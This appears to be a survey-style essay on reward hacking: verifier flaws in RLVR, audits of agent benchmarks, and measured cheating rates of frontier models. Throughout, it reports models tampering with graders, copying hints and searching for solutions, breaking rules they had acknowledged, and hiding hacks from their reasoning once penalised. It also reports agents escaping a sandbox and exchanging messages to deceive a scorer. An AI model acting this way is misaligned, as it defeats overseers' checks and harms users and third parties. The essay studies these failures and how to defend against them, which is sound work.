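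A fixed program can have an exploitable flaw as well. Helff and colleagues, also cited in Gupta and Joshi's review, studied a task in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models trained against it often listed the labels one by one instead of stating a rule. One model did this on up to 74 percent of hard tasks.

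### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) examined what happens when right answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts earn the same reward. In their language model experiment, each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right two digits but has at least one mistake earlier. The policy can therefore earn the reward by copying the hint.

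The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. In some runs they added a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an answer the verifier accepted is correct.

| | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
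| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| After GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| After GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Copied hints and correct answers earned the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why copying won. Under idealized training, Moya and colleagues show, accepted errors become a larger share of accepted answers exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

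Here s_G is the direction in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of a correct answer. s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected answers, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The product before the plus sign is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the policy prefer accepted errors to correct answers. The squared term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to spread.

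The starting policy therefore matters as much as the verifier. In a simpler simulation, when half the accepted responses were wrong at the start, the proportion of correct responses fell throughout training. When 30 percent were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10 percent were wrong, it rose along with the reward.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of a training run cannot reveal these errors. Suppose the real task had been to get only the last two digits right. Every prompt, response, reward and update could have been the same, and every accepted answer would have been correct. A monitor with only this record cannot distinguish the two cases, and more rewards from the same verifier won't help. The monitor needs other information about what counts as correct.

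The audits supply that information. The correction estimates which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, removes any part that would change the overall acceptance rate, and pushes the model in the opposite direction. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers required only 72 labels per run on average. A simpler correction without the acceptance-rate adjustment took longer to reach similar accuracy.

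The researchers had taught the policy to copy, and they put a hint in every prompt, so this experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. A program also supplied perfect audit labels. Such labels would be much harder to get when the verifier is flawed because nobody knows how to write a better one.

### Gains from random rewards

RLVR can raise a model's benchmark score even when the rewards are random, so accurate rewards may not fully explain why it works. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

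Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a feature of the learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping strengthens what the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with maths.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues argue instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a problem from its first 60 percent for 54.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

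Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation because they calculate that its effect is too small. They also found gains from random rewards in other model families, and attribute these gains to the strength of the model. The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question is still open.

None of these explanations requires the random reward to contain information about the answers. This weakens much of the benchmark evidence about verifiers, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

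### Whether verification removes the proxy problem

Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is partly right, since training cannot alter a program that runs separately from the model. It can alter a judge that shares the policy's parameters. When Dash and colleagues had a policy judge its own responses against a checklist, the policy became more lenient instead of more accurate, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. A frozen reward model also avoids this failure, so the advantage comes from keeping the judge fixed, not from using a rule.

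The opposing view is that a verified reward can also be a proxy, because the chosen check may not test everything its designers want. A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi also review, found statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. Even in school maths, a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive if the designers also want valid reasoning. How many false positives a checking program produces therefore depends on what it is used for.

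The evidence favors this second view, but some rewards are still more reliable than others. When only the final answer matters and the reference answer is correct, an answer-matching rule gives few false positives for a policy to exploit. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers, which slows learning and lowers final accuracy but seldom trains the policy to exploit the rule.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that rewards should come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions, not from a person's judgment of those actions in advance. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. A fitness assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep.

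This would correct a weakness of preference labels, since labelers often cannot know which advice would have worked. Someone would still have to decide which consequences to measure and how much each one counts. A lower resting heart rate is not the same as better health, and the points in CoastRunners were a measured consequence of how the boat moved. Silver and Sutton suggest using user feedback to adjust which measurements count, so human judgment would still help define the reward.

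### When a score is safe to optimize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues that lists the boat race among its examples, gives a formal test. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

proxy(π₂) > proxy(π₁) but true(π₂) < true(π₁),

where each term is the policy's expected return under that reward. The digit-replacement policy before and after GRPO is such a pair. So are two policies on Gao and colleagues' curve, one at the peak and one beyond it.

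This standard is demanding because, as Aouad and colleagues summarize the paper's main result, an unhackable proxy must rank policies in the same order as the true reward, apart from trivial cases. If the verifier reliably accepts even one wrong answer, that order breaks, since a policy that always gives that answer earns more than one that is right 90 percent of the time and rejected otherwise. The order can also break if the verifier always rejects one right answer. A policy that always answers correctly in a form the rule doesn't recognize earns nothing, while one that is right a tenth of the time in the expected form earns 0.1.

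Purely random errors do not break the order. With the rates from the worked example, a policy's expected reward is

0.05 + 0.75 × the share of its answers that are right,

so a more accurate policy always earns more. That verifier is unhackable even when only a quarter of the rewarded attempts are right. A verifier that is wrong about only one response in a million is hackable if it accepts that wrong response every time.

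Few real verifiers or reward models can meet this standard over all possible policies, so a more practical test covers only the policies that training is likely to reach. A limit on KL divergence narrows that set, and Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that the limit should grow only logarithmically with the amount of preference data. A policy may be unable to produce the response that would be scored wrongly, but a stronger one may learn to. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

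## Whether passing a grader means that the task was done

A maths verifier checks the final answer, which is often all the developer cares about. An agent may take a hundred actions before its grader runs, and the grader usually checks only the state they produced. In one test from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests on models, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

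Evidence about how often this happens comes from audits of graders, from training runs with flawed rewards, and from tests of finished models.

### Wrong graders, underspecified tasks and altered scores

An undeserved pass may be due to the grader, the instruction or the agent's conduct, and each needs a different fix, though people often call all such passes reward hacking. Harbor's Go task, in which the model has to compile a program without editing its source code, could go wrong in any of these ways.

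| Fault | Example in the Go task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is wrong | No test checks whether the agent edited the source code | Add the missing test |
| The task is underspecified | A test requires a version number that the instruction never mentions | Add it to the instruction, or drop the test |
| The agent alters what the grader reads | The agent writes its own result into the reward file | Keep the file where the agent cannot change it |

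A wrong grader can accept bad work or reject good work. If a task is underspecified, two competent engineers could reasonably do different things, but the grader will accept only one result. An agent can also alter what the grader reads, even if the instruction and the tests are sound. Only this last fault is what Everitt and colleagues call tampering.

Real cases can be harder to classify. If the instruction for the build cache didn't mention other teams' files, the task was underspecified, though most employers would expect an engineer to check before deleting them. Gray Swan counts the deletion as cheating.

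### Audits of agent benchmarks

Labs rarely publish the environments they train on, so public audits mostly cover benchmarks, which have the same parts. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that an attempt passes if and only if it succeeded at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

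Some requests in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, but an agent that returned nothing also passed. It passed 38 percent of the section's tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

In KernelBench, models write fast code for graphics processors, and the benchmark checks the code by comparing its output with a reference program's on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because the inputs were not varied enough. For instance, the function relu(x) returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a test that used only negative inputs would accept a program that always returned 0. KernelBench also left the correct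 answers in memory that the submitted code could read, which better test inputs would not have fixed.

An agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, flaws in how the benchmark matched text raised scores by 5.2 percent.

Some faults made agents' scores too low. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which hidden assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3 percent. Limits on how often agents could load WebArena's sites also made some of its tasks impossible to finish.

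Audits like these can show that a fault exists, and the empty agent's score indicates how much one fault could distort results, but they don't show how much ordinary models benefited. GPT-4o may have got most of its 35 percent by completing the tasks, since nobody had trained it not to reply. But if a developer used the same tasks for reinforcement learning, a policy with a 35 percent success rate could get more reward by never replying.

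### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a code repository and a report of a problem, then runs tests on the agent's patch. Its 500 tasks passed a human review meant to remove faulty ones, so the benchmark is useful for checking how well such reviews work.

Some of its tests are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found agents could pass 5.2 percent of the problems without a correct patch. The figure was 7.7 percent in SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of problems. Although these shares are small, such errors made 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard wrong.

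Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced particular details of the code and rejected other working solutions. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not specify.

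The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty problems are likely to be among them. The figure corresponds to about 82 problems. Even if the 362 problems that OpenAI did not choose had no faults, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be flawed.

According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro, a successor meant to be better, and found faults serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance in about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks. Overly strict tests were again among the main problems.

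A strict test can skew training even if it never rewards bad work. If no attempt can pass, the model learns nothing from the task and the developer loses only the computing time. But a narrow test may pass the occasional attempt that happens to match the original programmer's choices, and GRPO then reinforces that attempt over others that solved the problem equally well. This gives a model that has memorized the published patch an advantage over one that reasons from the description.

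### What models learn from flawed rewards

Audits find loopholes, but only a training run can show whether a policy will use them. In a small example from OpenEnv, the open-source environment project, a model writes code for an image of a pelican riding a bicycle. One part of the score comes from programs that check the drawing's structure, such as whether its geometry fits the number of wheels. Another comes from a judge that looks at the picture and fills in a checklist.

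The structural checks could reward the bicycle without the bird. OpenEnv's maintainers report on the Agentic AI Foundation's website that adding a judge to look at the picture didn't solve the problem, because its feedback gave the model too little to learn from. This is possibly because the judge rejected nearly every bird. GRPO would then have had few differences between attempts to work with, even if every judgment was correct.

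Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* gives results for one drawing of each of 30 combinations of animals and vehicles. The median reward was 0.838 out of 1. The lowest was 0.362, for a hedgehog on a tandem, because the judge did not accept the animal. A capybara on a unicycle scored 0.333 for structure until a correction to the checking program raised this to 1.000. One drawing per combination cannot show how reliable the scoring is, according to the documentation. The training example is also a demonstration on a single prompt, so it illustrates a partial reward but does not measure how common the problem is.

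Anthropic's November 2025 study examined what else a model learns when hacking is rewarded. The researchers first trained a model on artificial documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments, taken from the company's production training, where cheating could succeed. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the point when it succeeded in more than 2 percent of episodes. At about that point, the model also began to behave worse on all six of the study's tests for misaligned behaviour. For comparison, the researchers ran the same environments with hacking discouraged.

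This suggests that the harm from an exploitable grader can go beyond a few undeserved passes, since the effects reached behaviour that the coding tasks didn't test. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often a model would discover such exploits by itself, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge in advance. It also doesn't show that every wrong reward has this effect. A model that gets credit for a faulty program because the tests missed a case may not have tried to cheat.

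A developer who notices cheating may try to penalise it, but the penalty can change what the model says more than what it does. Google came across an example when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. The relevant passage, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, gives these results:

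| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 hacks at first and the number rose by the same 26 percent. The hacks the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a drop of about a tenth, although the total had risen by about a quarter. This is a rough illustration, because the 26 percent refers to features of the solutions, not confirmed hacks.

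In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop. But it was a single small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

### How often finished models cheat

Tests of finished models show how they behave after training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early report of such tests by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents can work independently. METR had first tried its software development and AI research tasks on people and agents, partly to make the tasks harder to cheat on. In some attempts, the newest models still altered what the grader reads by changing tests or scoring code, often successfully.

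Gray Swan offers a broader comparison. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The results include:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
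| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise. Smaller differences are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different patterns. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would be much worse off with the first model.

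Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than fooling a grader. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, as in the build cache example. The scores therefore don't measure the share of passes that a grader would wrongly award. They also can't be used to determine why a model cheats less. Its developer may have used better graders or trained it specifically not to cheat, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

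The company keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measures more directly how many passes are genuine. The study audited each of 1,518 attempts, in which 22 models tried 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so about 37 percent of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, while others found the answers in the evaluation system's files. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of honest solutions.

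Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to review logs of agents on several benchmarks and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. Kouremetis cites NIST's Cybench result, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs for that set of cybersecurity tasks. In Kouremetis's study, passes that involved cheating made up 15.4 percent of all attempts, about fifty times NIST's rate. The 37 percent figure isn't comparable because it is a share of passes only.

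The two audits could have reached different results even if both were careful. NIST analysed old logs collected for other purposes and warned that its tool could miss cases. The audits also covered different models, and an agent can look up a solution only if it has internet access. NIST classes such lookups as solution contamination, which it defines as using information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. Whether a lookup counts as a fault in the agent or in the environment depends partly on whether anyone told the agent not to look.

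In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cheating meant going beyond the permitted scope of a task or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Underspecification does not explain these cases well, because the models had described the rules they then broke.

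Attempts to reach a scorer can spread to systems outside the package. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. This was one incident, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

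### How well hardening works

The people who build environments know about these problems. Besides revising their graders repeatedly, they hide the tests, have experts solve tasks without seeing the reference solution, and read transcripts of what agents did. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and each addresses only some of the faults.

Repeated checking can remove many wrong passes. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with a particularly complicated grader, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, an improvement that cybersecurity experts confirmed. The checklist includes an automatic solver, much like Harbor's reference solution, and a close look at unusual results. For example, if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may have shortcuts. Running an agent that does nothing is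 another quick check, and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score.

A blind solve is a better check for underspecified tasks. An engineer who doesn't know what the original programmer wrote will probably fail a narrow test, which will show the builder that the instruction is missing something. SWE-bench Verified suggests that human review is not always enough, since people had already reviewed its 500 problems. But the case for blind solves rests mainly on this reasoning and on what one founder told Barber and Denain. No published measurement compares tasks with and without them. A successful blind solve also doesn't show whether the grader accepts wrong solutions.

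Hidden tests and locked files protect the grader from the agent, but they don't correct a test that is wrong. In experiments on machine learning engineering, agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of ordinary runs. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but increased running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent. The researchers also scripted two kinds of attack. Each defence alone blocked only one kind, and a combination blocked both. These experiments are the clearest evidence that a technical barrier works, though they cover only three tasks and two language models.

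Instructions help less. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for the solution. A stricter prompt listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and a prompt made four models cheat more often. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation system, so a developer who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

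Reading transcripts can catch faults that the final state doesn't show, such as an answer copied from a file. AISI has too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses a language model to check each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats its results as lower bounds.

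Such a monitor can detect cheating more easily when a model explains what it is doing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A monitor that relied on these rationales would miss the other 28 percent unless the model's actions revealed the cheating. Google's accidental penalty shows how training can make this worse, and the company cites the run as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's wider approach to safety for the model. A builder who finds cheating in transcripts can still correct the grader or remove the task, and neither fix directly rewards the model for hiding its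 reasons.
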